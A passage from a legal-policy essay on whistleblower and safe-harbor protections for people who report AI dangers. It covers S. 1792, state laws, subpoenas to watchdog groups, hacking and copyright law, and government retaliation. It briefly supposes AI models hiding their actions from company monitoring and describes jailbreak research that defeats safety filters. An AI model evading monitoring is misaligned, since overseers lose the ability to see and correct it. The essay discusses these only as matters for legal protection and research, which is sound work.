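Now suppose the engineer has measured how well the last three models hid their actions from the company's monitoring. The engineer predicts that the next model will evade it completely and warns that the company has no plan for this. The prediction rests on evidence, but the company would call it speculation because the dangerous model does not exist yet. The engineer would have a better answer if training had begun, or if the company's own documents contained the same forecast. Disagreement among experts should not defeat the claim, because qualified people can reasonably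 hold a view that others reject.

### What counts as failing to "appropriately respond"

The Whistleblower Protection Act protects reports of a substantial and specific danger regardless of how the employer has responded, whereas S. 1792 protects reports that someone has failed to respond appropriately to such a danger. Gitau and colleagues say no other federal whistleblower law uses this wording, and they want Congress to delete it. They argue that workers would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial.

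They somewhat overstate the burden, since the worker would need only a reasonable belief on both points. But the wording creates another problem for the first person to notice a danger. If the engineer reports the escape within an hour, the company will not have had time to respond, and a manager who dismissed the engineer that afternoon could argue that the report described a danger but not a failure to respond to it. Someone who waited a month and then complained about the company's inaction would have a clearer claim, although an immediate report would have served the public better.

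Safety testers find dangerous behaviour every day, and finding it is no sign of misconduct. A company might defend the wording on that ground, but the bill forbids retaliation against the person who reports the danger; it does not punish the company for having a dangerous model. A company that is handling the danger well has no need to retaliate, so deleting the phrase would burden responsible companies very little. If the phrase stays, the engineer reporting the danger should state what the company has done so far and why that is not enough.

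### The journalist and the outside evaluator

S. 1792 does not list journalists among the people who may receive a report, so an employee who told only a newspaper would be unprotected, as were the Boeing auditors who sued under Sarbanes-Oxley. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure when an earlier report has brought no adequate action within a reasonable time, when the danger is imminent and serious, or when reporting through the usual channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. The protection would not cover classified information.

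They describe this as unprecedented in the United States, but the Whistleblower Protection Act already lets civil servants take many warnings to the press. The harder issue is that, under their proposal, a court would decide only afterwards whether an internal report had failed, so an employee who misjudged what counts as a reasonable time could lose both the job and the case.

The bill is less clear about whether it protects reports to an outside evaluator. It covers reports to another individual "working for the employer" who appears to have authority to investigate. Tomek Korbak's dispute with OpenAI, for example, was over his contact with the evaluator METR. Under S. 1792, an employee in his position could argue that METR's investigators were working for OpenAI, though METR might dislike that argument because its credibility depends on its independence. The employee would also have to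 show that the communication concerned an AI violation or a security vulnerability, and that he was dismissed because of it. If Congress wants staff to speak freely to invited evaluators, it should add those evaluators to the bill's list of people who can receive protected reports.

### Three gaps and the laws that could fill them

Sayidali and colleagues identify three gaps in the federal proposals. The first is that the bills help only people who have already spoken up. The bills would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against a whistleblower, but not from asking staff to sign one that appears to forbid reports. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 GAO finding that sweeping agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know the agreements can't be enforced. They would borrow from SEC Rule 21F-17, under which the SEC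 brought a record number of cases in fiscal year 2024, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty.

A similar rule for AI would need someone to enforce it. The SEC can act before any worker suffers retaliation, whereas S. 1792 relies on complaints from workers who have already suffered it. Gitau and colleagues propose letting the Labor Department fine an organisation up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion.

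The second gap is that the bills protect only people a company pays. Invited testers and unpaid academics can lose access to a model if they find something inconvenient. Sayidali and colleagues point to the SEC's whistleblower programme, which rewards outsiders as well as employees, but a reward does not restore a researcher's access. Gitau and colleagues offer a closer fit by proposing to cover anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They draw on section 4712, which protects contractors' staff even though the government does not employ them, and on the Lawson ruling on Sarbanes-Oxley. Their proposal would still exclude a researcher who tests a public chatbot without the company's agreement.

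The third gap is equity. Sayidali and colleagues want one sentence stating that taking back a whistleblower's equity is unlawful retaliation, but they name no statute to copy. The bill already forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which a court could apply to a company that cancelled a former employee's shares. It is less clear whether double back pay would include unvested shares. Gitau and colleagues note that Sarbanes-Oxley has a broad "make whole" standard, but that a California court has held that stock options are not wages.

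Whether back pay includes equity can make a large difference. Engineers at Anthropic report median total pay of about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity, according to figures Gitau and colleagues cite. For an engineer out of work for a year, double back pay would be about $1.1 million with equity and roughly $480,000 to $620,000 without it.

Daniel Kokotajlo risked his shares by refusing to sign an agreement. S. 1792 protects people who provide information or assist an investigation, and refusing to sign does neither, so an equity clause alone would not have protected him. To protect someone in his position, Congress would need to forbid the agreement as well as the loss of equity.

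### Rewards and secure reporting channels

S. 1792 offers whistleblowers no reward. The SEC funds its rewards from penalties, but a company that ignores a danger without breaking the law owes no penalty. Congress could pay rewards from general funds, or create fines for unsafe conduct and give whistleblowers a share. Gitau and colleagues suggest instead letting a whistleblower who wins a case receive unvested shares early, which would reward only people who had suffered retaliation. Larger payments might prompt more warnings, but they could also encourage workers to exaggerate a risk or hold back a report until it was worth more.

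The bill also does not require any agency to run a secure channel or to answer the reports it receives. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide to best practice, makes separate recommendations on disclosure channels and agency duties. Both matter for AI because a warning may contain details that would help a thief or a hacker, which makes an ordinary congressional email account a poor place to send it. A designated office with encrypted messaging and technical staff would protect the company's secrets as well as the worker's identity.

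According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft Great American AI Act would require confidential mechanisms for reporting critical safety incidents, open to the public as well as to developers. Unlike SB 53, it would not require companies to give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel.

### Progress in Congress and the defence bill amendment

The U.S. Senate referred the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions on 15 May 2025. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he does not control when the bill receives a hearing. About a year later, BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, listed a seventh sponsor, the Democrat Elissa Slotkin, but still gave the referral as the last action. MeriTalk named the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, both of California, as the leaders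 of the House companion bill, H.R. 3460.

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, tried a faster route on 24 June 2026 by filing Senate Amendment 6115 to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues call its protections "nearly identical" to those of S. 1792. They say it adds protection for contractors, but S. 1792 already covers them. The Congressional Record (2026) lists the amendment as ordered to "lie on the table", so senators could call it up later. It was one of more than 200 amendments listed that day, and most filed amendments never receive a vote.

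On 8 December 2026 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the committee's bill of 16 June and the bill the House passed on 22 July. The committee had finished its bill eight days before Grassley and Coons filed their amendment. The amendment's protections could have entered the negotiated text only if the negotiators added them or one of the two earlier bills contained something similar. The committee's announcement does not mention whistleblowers, but it is too brief to show whether the text includes the protections.

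The amendment's subject alone would not have excluded it from the defense bill, because the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also contains divisions on water projects, forests and "Other Matters". Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate had each released a version that day. AI workers cannot rely on the amendment until Congress enacts a final text that includes it.

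A narrower bill, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act (S. 4631), has made more progress, passing the Senate in May 2026. The text in Congress.wiki (2026) replaces "an employee" with "a protected individual" in section 4701, which covers defence contractors' staff. The bill is not specific to AI, but it could help some people who work for AI companies with military contracts.

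### The Great American AI Act and state law

In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Section 113 copies most of S. 1792, including the coverage of contractors, the Labor Department complaint, double back pay and the ban on waivers. But it defines an AI violation only as a violation of federal law, and it omits security vulnerabilities.

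Section 113 may still protect warnings about dangers, because it also covers "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the Whistleblower Protection Act, one of which includes substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the draft as protecting reports of violations of federal AI laws and does not mention this cross-reference. If the cross-reference works as written, an engineer could report a danger without showing that the company had failed to respond appropriately, which would be an improvement on S. 1792.

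A company could object that those paragraphs apply only to government employees. The engineer could answer that the cross-reference would then have almost no effect in a section about private employers. Taken literally, though, the words could protect an employee of almost any business who reported gross mismanagement to Congress, whether or not it involved AI. A court might hesitate to read an AI bill as a general whistleblower law, so the drafters would do better to write out the danger standard in full.

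Section 121 of the draft would prevent states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it, whereas section 113 has no end date. Development includes training a model and deciding before release whether it is safe enough. The ban would not affect generally applicable laws or rules about AI after its release, so California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 would remain enforceable.

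SB 53 is in more danger. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, lists it among the laws the draft would "federalize", along with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and the Future of Privacy Forum expects the ban to affect those three most. Trahan's office also says that general labour and workplace protections would remain. SB 53's whistleblower rules partly fit both descriptions. They are in California's Labor Code and concern how employers treat staff, but they apply only to companies that develop frontier models. An employee could argue that they regulate employment and not development, but the draft does not clearly settle this.

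If California's whistleblower rules no longer applied, workers there would lose the anonymous reporting channel, the monthly updates and employers' duty to tell staff about their rights. But contractors and employees outside the safety team would gain federal protection, and they would not need to report a risk of more than 50 casualties to qualify. The draft would also make many of SB 53's safety duties federal law, so anyone reporting that a company had broken its safety framework would be reporting a federal violation.

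Several safety groups consider the exchange a bad one. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but told Roll Call (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026) that it did not justify overriding the states. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*) that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". That fairly describes the ban on state development laws, but section 113 by itself would not stop a state from giving workers more protection, and Congress could pass it without section 121.

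### The arguments over S. 1792

Grassley argues that too many people in AI feel unable to speak up, and that whistleblowers help Congress keep pace with the industry. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) emphasises that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage reports to the government. The Institute for Law & AI traces the bill partly to the controversy over OpenAI's exit paperwork.

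In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy, whose committee has the bill. They included the National Whistleblower Center, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Government Accountability Project and the National Employment Law Project. In the passages of the letter that Senator Chuck Grassley's office published, they argue that employees have often warned about AI before regulators did, frequently over conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". The Tech Oversight Project also signed, so its objection to the Great American AI Act does not extend to federal whistleblower protection.

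Critics could object that the bill is too broad. It defines AI to include any system that learns from data, and it covers violations of federal law "committed during" the use of AI. Read literally, that might include a wage violation at a restaurant that uses AI to plan shifts. The bill excludes common products that contain AI, such as word processors, but the exclusion appears in only one part of a long definition. Supporters can reply that a worker who reports a crime deserves protection whatever software the employer uses. Congress could still require a real connection between the violation and the AI without weakening protection for safety warnings.

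Companies also worry about leaks. OnLabor's *The fight to protect AI whistleblowers* accepts that lawmakers must weigh disclosure against legitimate trade secrets, but argues that S. 1792 protects more people than California's law while safeguarding employers' interests. The bill's list of recipients supports this view, since it leaves out the press, competitors and the public. But a worker may report to any of 535 voting members of Congress, few of whose offices can store technical secrets safely. A secure reporting channel would address this weakness better than narrowing the right to report.

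A third objection is the cost of litigation. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could report a danger first and then threaten to sue. The contributing-factor test would make such a claim easier to start, and the risk of owing double back pay might encourage a company to settle. But the employee would still need a reasonable belief in the danger, and a company with good records from before the report could prove it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The objection is stronger against an amendment proposed by Gitau and colleagues, which would have courts presume retaliation if the punishment came within 90 days of the report.

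The burden on small firms is the hardest objection to dismiss. S. 1792 covers employers of any size, whereas the main federal law on employment discrimination exempts those with fewer than 15 workers. A start-up with six staff could spend a large part of its budget defending one weak claim. But the bill requires no notices, audits or reporting systems, so a small firm that never faces a complaint would pay almost nothing. A size exemption would also deny protection to workers at small firms that guard model weights or test dangerous systems for larger companies. Congress could instead limit the doubling of back pay for very small employers and keep the ban on retaliation for all.

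Charlie Bullock said on Lawfare's podcast *A Right to Warn* that he did not consider the bill a giveaway to industry and thought that "at most" it did not go far enough.

### Federal agencies remain free to act

S. 1792's ban on retaliation would apply to employers ("No employer may"). The bill would let an engineer sue an AI company for retaliation, but it would not limit what a federal agency did with the engineer's report or name. The FBI could still open an assessment, and the IRS could still examine a watchdog group that publicised the warning, subject to the laws that govern those agencies. An independent researcher would gain no protection against either the company or the government.

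Most of the proposed amendments would not change this. The main exception concerns workers on visas, who may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs. Gitau and colleagues propose requiring the Department of Homeland Security to give such a worker permission to work and a stay of removal for up to two years, renewable while the complaint continued. The worker would need credible evidence that the employer's retaliation had put their status at risk. The clause would not apply if the State Department revoked the visa because it disliked what the worker had said.

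The Great American AI Act comes closest to addressing government pressure in section 141, which orders a study of how federal agencies influence AI companies' decisions about content. The study must recommend legislation to give individuals redress against unlawful government censorship. The section would not itself give critics a right to sue.

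## Researchers and watchdogs outside the companies

The independent researcher in the running example showed that a chatbot's safety filters fail in several languages. Whistleblower law gives this researcher almost no protection because the researcher has no job at the company to lose or regain. S. 1792 would not change this. The company can still close the researcher's account or sue.

### Terms of service

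Researchers must open an account and accept the company's terms to test most leading chatbots. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited many of the methods that expose flaws, such as bypassing a model's guardrails. A company can close the account of a researcher who breaks its terms or sue for breach of contract.

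Account closure is the more common danger. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public interest research. They withheld most details to keep the researchers anonymous, so outsiders cannot judge whether the companies had good reasons. In the one case they described, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. Replacing closed accounts can cost hundreds of dollars, and a company may also block the researcher's credit card and email address.

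Some researchers respond by studying milder problems or sharing their findings only with friends, according to the group's informal discussions with colleagues. The group acknowledged that this sample left out people who had given up such research. Researchers can avoid suspension by running a model on their own computers, but only if the developer has released its weights.

A contract lawsuit is harder for the company to win because the company must usually show that the breach caused a loss. In 2023 the social media company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had broken X's terms by collecting posts and had reported on hate speech on the site. X wanted compensation for lost advertising. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X appealed.

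### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. It allows prosecutions and civil suits. If breaking a website's terms counted as exceeding authorised access, almost any unwelcome test of a chatbot could be hacking.

The Supreme Court rejected a broad reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in Van Buren v. United States (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a licence plate database for money. His department forbade that use, but the Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to obtain the information in the database, whatever his purpose. A researcher who types a forbidden prompt from a valid account can make the same argument.

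The ruling leaves some risk because the Court did not decide whether a contract alone could put part of a computer off limits or whether that requires a technical barrier. A prompt that extracts another user's messages looks much more like entering a closed area than one that produces an offensive joke does. Opening a new account after a ban is riskier still. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit ruled against a company that kept using Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block it.

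Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the Act. The policy covers testing done solely to find or fix a security flaw, provided the testing is designed to avoid harm and the results are used mainly to improve security or safety. The department also tells prosecutors not to treat an ordinary breach of a website's terms as hacking. But it can withdraw the policy, which doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing. A company that sues must generally show a loss of at least $5,000, and Van Buren suggests that the loss must come from technical harm, such as corrupted files, not bad publicity.

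The policy's wording fits AI research poorly. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice in one language has a safety problem, but no security breach has occurred. A researcher could argue that a method for defeating the safety filters is a security flaw, but racial bias would be harder to describe that way.

### Technical locks and copyright law

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, which can include software. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the law contains some permanent exemptions, and the Librarian of Congress can add temporary ones every three years. One temporary exemption covers good-faith security research. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for another that would let them test AI systems for bias and harmful outputs.

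Supporters of the proposed section 1201 exemption cited an open letter about the fear of legal action, signed by more than 350 AI researchers and professionals. HPC and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Letter* (2024) called the number of signatures evidence of a broad chilling effect. The signatures are good evidence that researchers were worried, but weaker evidence that section 1201 was the cause. Opponents quoted in IBM's *Debate rages over DMCA Section 1201 exemption for generative AI* objected that the petitioners had not identified any locks on AI models that they needed to bypass.

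The Librarian of Congress refused the exemption in October 2024, partly because there was too little evidence that section 1201 had deterred research, according to *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* by HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, thought the harm came from "third-party control of online platforms". She had a point, since a copyright exemption would not reopen a suspended account. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another federal agency, had supported an exemption modelled on the one for security research.

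In its refusal, the Copyright Office clarified that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*. This should help someone who sends unusual prompts from a valid account. It would be much less useful to someone who broke encryption to reach a model's weights, and a court could disagree with the Office. Researchers can ask again in the 2027 round.

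### The proposed safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies close these gaps themselves by making two public commitments. The first is a legal safe harbor, in which a company would promise not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research within its published rules. It would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms that forbid the testing. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would state publicly that the research was done in good faith.

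The second commitment, a technical safe harbor, would protect researchers' accounts. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith researchers, would offer a transparent appeal, and would restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. It would also promise not to limit research just because the results might hurt its interests.

In return, researchers would have to test only the systems covered by the rules, avoid disrupting them, and report flaws promptly. They would usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days. If a flaw exposed other people's data, they would stop testing, report it and delete their copies.

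A safe harbor gives researchers little protection if the company alone decides who acted in good faith. In 2024, both Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision in their safe harbors for security research. Longpre and colleagues wanted good faith to be judged by the researcher's conduct, which a court could review.

Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI saw an early draft and extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", although the limits remained unclear. IBM (2025) published a policy that protects research into security flaws. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) released the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that protects researchers only once a company adopts it. CyberScoop describes it as an attempt to give people who study AI flaws protection similar to that in the Justice Department's policy, including for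 work on AI safety. No leading AI developer appears to have made both of the 2024 commitments in full.

The main objection is that criminals would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection would depend on what people did, so anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose it. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, for example, excludes research done for extortion. This is a good answer for lawsuits, because a company can examine the evidence before it sues, but it is less convincing for account suspensions. If someone asks a chatbot fifty times how to grow a pathogen, the company has to decide quickly whether to cut them off, because finding out a month later that the person was a terrorist would be too late.

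Longpre and colleagues accept that it is difficult to tell researchers from attackers. They suggest letting universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. That would reduce the danger, but unaffiliated researchers might struggle to get approval. Companies unwilling to share control could keep the power to suspend researchers and let them appeal to an independent reviewer. Advance approval seems better for the riskiest tests, while an appeal should be enough for a study of bias.

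Neither commitment would bind prosecutors, and some content, such as sexual images of children, can be illegal to generate even as a test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that safe harbors protect researchers from both lawsuits and account suspensions without giving them blanket immunity. It also notes that companies can promise much of this by contract before any legislation passes.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

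A watchdog group that never tests a company's systems faces little risk under hacking law, but a company involved in a lawsuit can still send it a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, even if the group is not a party to the case. In federal civil cases, the company's lawyers can do this without first asking a judge.

Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, sued the company over its plan to become a for-profit business, and OpenAI used subpoenas in its defence. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits had disclosed subpoenas from OpenAI by 20 October 2025. They included Encode, the Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute and the San Francisco Foundation. Most had criticised the company's restructuring.

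Encode had three full-time employees. It had worked on SB 53 and filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. In August a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at home as he sat down to dinner. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, reprints the nine requests. Several concerned Musk's possible role in founding, funding or directing Encode, but others went much further:

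- the name of every funder, with the amount and date of each contribution
- all documents about OpenAI's governance or any change to it
- all documents about SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI

The Midas Project had one employee, its founder Tyler Johnston, and had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year. OpenAI asked it for all its funding sources and all its documents on the company's restructuring. Johnston said this amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about it. Some of the former employees had spoken in confidence. Another group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, reportedly had to answer requests about SB 1047 and a bill that might have blocked the restructuring.

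Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether competitors were funding or coordinating its critics. He thought it odd for a safety group to side with Musk, and said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. He said subpoenas were routine and that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only proposed changes to align it with other standards.

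Calvin said Musk had never funded or spoken to Encode, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics while lawmakers were still considering SB 53. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great" (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*).

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask Encode about Musk, since Encode had filed a brief in the case, but that does not explain a demand for every document about SB 53, most of which would have nothing to do with him. Kwon is right that lawyers often start with broad requests, but a tiny nonprofit has to pay someone to negotiate them down. The San Francisco Foundation says it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. None of this proves that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone, but James Grimmelmann, a law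 professor at Cornell, told Field that the requests would have a chilling effect anyway. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees.

The groups mostly kept their documents. Encode sent a formal objection and heard nothing more, and Kwon later said that the exchange of evidence had closed. In August 2025, a magistrate judge temporarily blocked OpenAI from making further requests about Musk's offer to buy the company and Meta's possible involvement, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025). The judge had reconsidered an earlier decision after seeing how much OpenAI was seeking. The ruling did not settle whether the subpoenas to the nonprofits were proper.

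Free legal help saved Encode thousands of dollars or more. Every insurer Johnston approached for legal cover turned him down, at least one because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. That lawsuit ended in May 2026 when a jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

### Defences against subpoenas and lawsuits

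The cheapest defence against a subpoena is to object to its scope. Under the federal rules, someone outside the lawsuit can object in writing to a demand for documents, normally within 14 days, and then withhold the disputed documents unless the other side persuades a judge to order their release. Encode therefore benefited when OpenAI did not respond to its objection. A judge must cancel or narrow a subpoena that imposes an undue burden, and can make the sender pay the recipient's costs. A group that ignores a subpoena may lose its right to object and risks being held in contempt.

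The First Amendment offers a second defence because it binds any court that OpenAI asks to enforce a subpoena, though it does not bind OpenAI itself. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to name its members, because exposure would discourage people from joining. In 2021 the Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state.

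The Ninth Circuit applied this privilege to a private lawsuit in Perry v. Schwarzenegger (2010), where opponents of California's ban on same-sex marriage sought the internal messages of the campaign behind it. A group must first show that disclosure would probably discourage people from joining it or speaking freely within it. The other side must then show that the information is highly relevant, the request is narrow and the information is unavailable elsewhere. OpenAI would have struggled to meet this test for Encode's full donor list, since it could have asked Musk, a party to the case, what he had funded.

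The Ninth Circuit limited its ruling to private messages about campaign strategy. Encode could use the ruling to protect a staff discussion of how to win votes for SB 53, but probably not an email to a legislator. Encode would also find it hard to refuse to answer a narrow question about whether Musk had given money.

Many states have anti-SLAPP laws, which protect people from lawsuits meant to silence them. Under California's law, someone sued for speaking on a public issue can ask the court to strike the claim early. The plaintiff must then show that the claim has a reasonable chance of success, and a plaintiff who fails usually pays the defendant's legal fees. The judge in X's case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate used this law to strike the contract claim.

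Anti-SLAPP laws would have done little for Encode or the Midas Project, because OpenAI had subpoenaed them without suing them. California's law also does not apply to federal claims, so a researcher could not use it to strike out a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or section 1201. Some states have no anti-SLAPP law.

### Publishing a flaw found by breaking the rules

Suppose a researcher discovers that a company's chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent if someone asks in Yoruba. The researcher used a paid account in their own name, but the company's terms of service forbid trying to bypass the safety filters.

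The researcher has broken the contract, so the company can close the account. Winning damages would be harder, because the company's main loss would come from true statements about its product. The researcher has a good defence to a hacking claim under Van Buren, because they used a valid account and saw nobody else's data. Section 1201 is unlikely to apply to a prompt alone. The researcher's position would be much worse if the company had already banned them and they had returned under a false name.

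Before reporting the flaw, the researcher should save dated records of the tests, since the company might close the researcher's account as soon as it reads the report. The researcher should also check whether a safe harbor covers the tests. A policy limited to security flaws may not cover them, even if the company welcomes the report. Some reward programmes require secrecy, so accepting a payment could mean giving up the right to publish.

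The safest course is then to report the flaw privately, propose publishing in about 90 days, and ask the company in writing to confirm that it will not sue. If the company refuses or does not answer, the researcher can still publish. The article should identify the language, the type of request and how often the filters failed, but leave out the exact prompt and the chatbot's instructions, so that readers learn the product is unsafe without learning how to make the weapon. Leaving out the instructions also reduces the researcher's legal risk, because federal law makes it a crime to spread such instructions with the intent that someone use them to commit a violent crime.

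The company might reply that even this much detail would help attackers and ask for another three months. The request would be reasonable if the company were testing a fix and could give a date. If it had done nothing, the public would have a stronger interest in knowing, and a longer delay would mainly protect the company's reputation. The researcher, who lives in the United States on a temporary visa, would also have to consider how the government might react, which the company can't control, whatever it promises.

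## Government retaliation for speech and research

A promise from an AI company would not stop the State Department from cancelling a researcher's visa. The researcher's main protection is the First Amendment, which courts have rarely had to apply to critics of AI. The closest cases concern researchers who study social media, a group that monitors the press, and Anthropic, which had a dispute with the Defense Department over the military use of its models.

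### What a critic must prove

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) sets out the test for retaliation that federal courts in the western states use. The person suing must show that:

1. they engaged in activity the Constitution protects
2. the government's response would "chill a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing
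3. the protected activity was a substantial motivating factor in that response.

The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without any wish to retaliate, but proving that it lawfully could have is not enough.

Suppose a watchdog group criticizes a federal agency's contract with an AI company, and the agency then cancels a grant to the group. The First Amendment clearly protects criticism of public spending. Losing a grant would deter most small groups from speaking, though an angry post from an official probably would not. Causation is usually the hardest element to prove, because officials seldom write down a forbidden motive. Suspicious timing, hostile remarks about the speech and weak official explanations all help to show it.

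The group has a harder case to prove than an employee with a contributing-factor claim. It must show that its speech was a substantial factor in the government's action, and the government need only meet the ordinary civil standard of proof in response, rather than the higher clear and convincing standard.

Under the Supreme Court's decision in Hartman v. Moore (2006), critics who claim that the government prosecuted them in retaliation for their speech must usually prove that there was no probable cause for the charges. The Court left open whether a retaliatory investigation that never leads to charges can itself violate the Constitution.

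### Viewpoint discrimination and coercion

A retaliation claim depends on why officials punished a particular speaker, whereas viewpoint discrimination can occur without hostility toward any individual. A State Department rule that denied visas to everyone who favoured stricter chatbot filters, but not to people who wanted looser ones, would discriminate by viewpoint even if the officials applying it had never heard of the applicants. Courts nearly always strike down such rules.

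Officials can also suppress speech indirectly by threatening someone the speaker depends on. In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its gun-rights advocacy. She allegedly told one insurer that she would overlook unrelated violations if it cooperated. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the claim to proceed. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not use their power to coerce others into doing so. To identify coercion, courts consider the official's tone and authority, whether the recipient understood the message as a threat, and whether it mentioned consequences for refusing.

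The same rule would apply if a regulator hinted to a bank that lending to the watchdog group would invite an inspection. The group would still need evidence that the hint caused its loss. In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove their posts. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing to seek an injunction, largely because they had not shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were likely to cause future removals.

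### Court orders, legal fees and damages

A critic who wins against a federal agency can usually get a court order stopping the retaliation. The court can declare the action unlawful, issue an injunction against it, or set aside the agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act. A small nonprofit may also recover its legal fees unless the government's position was substantially justified.

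People can almost never recover damages from individual federal officers. Congress has allowed people to sue state and local officials for violating constitutional rights, but has passed no equivalent law for federal officials. In the 1970s, the Supreme Court allowed some suits against federal officers without a statute, but it has since refused to extend them to new kinds of cases.

The Supreme Court's decision in Egbert v. Boule (2022) is especially relevant to watchdog groups. Robert Boule, who ran an inn near the Canadian border, complained that a Border Patrol agent had pushed him to the ground. He alleged that the agent retaliated by reporting him to several agencies, including the IRS, which audited him. The Court held, without dissent on this point, that the First Amendment gave him no claim for damages against the agent. It reasoned that Congress is better placed to weigh the value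 of such suits against the risk that officers will hesitate to do their jobs.

Damages can be hard to win even against state officials. After the Supreme Court revived the NRA's case, an appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless earlier law clearly established that their conduct was unlawful.

### The visa policy on "censorship"

On 14 July 2026, Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended a visa policy that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had announced in May 2025. His decision in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Marco Rubio* is the most detailed ruling on government retaliation against technology researchers.

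An internal memorandum allowed the State Department to refuse visas to foreign nationals "responsible for, or complicit in" censorship of protected expression in the United States, and to their immediate families. Most of its examples were uses of government power, such as threatening to arrest people for activity on American platforms, fining the platforms or detaining their employees. In July the department revoked the visas of a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, several colleagues and members of their families.

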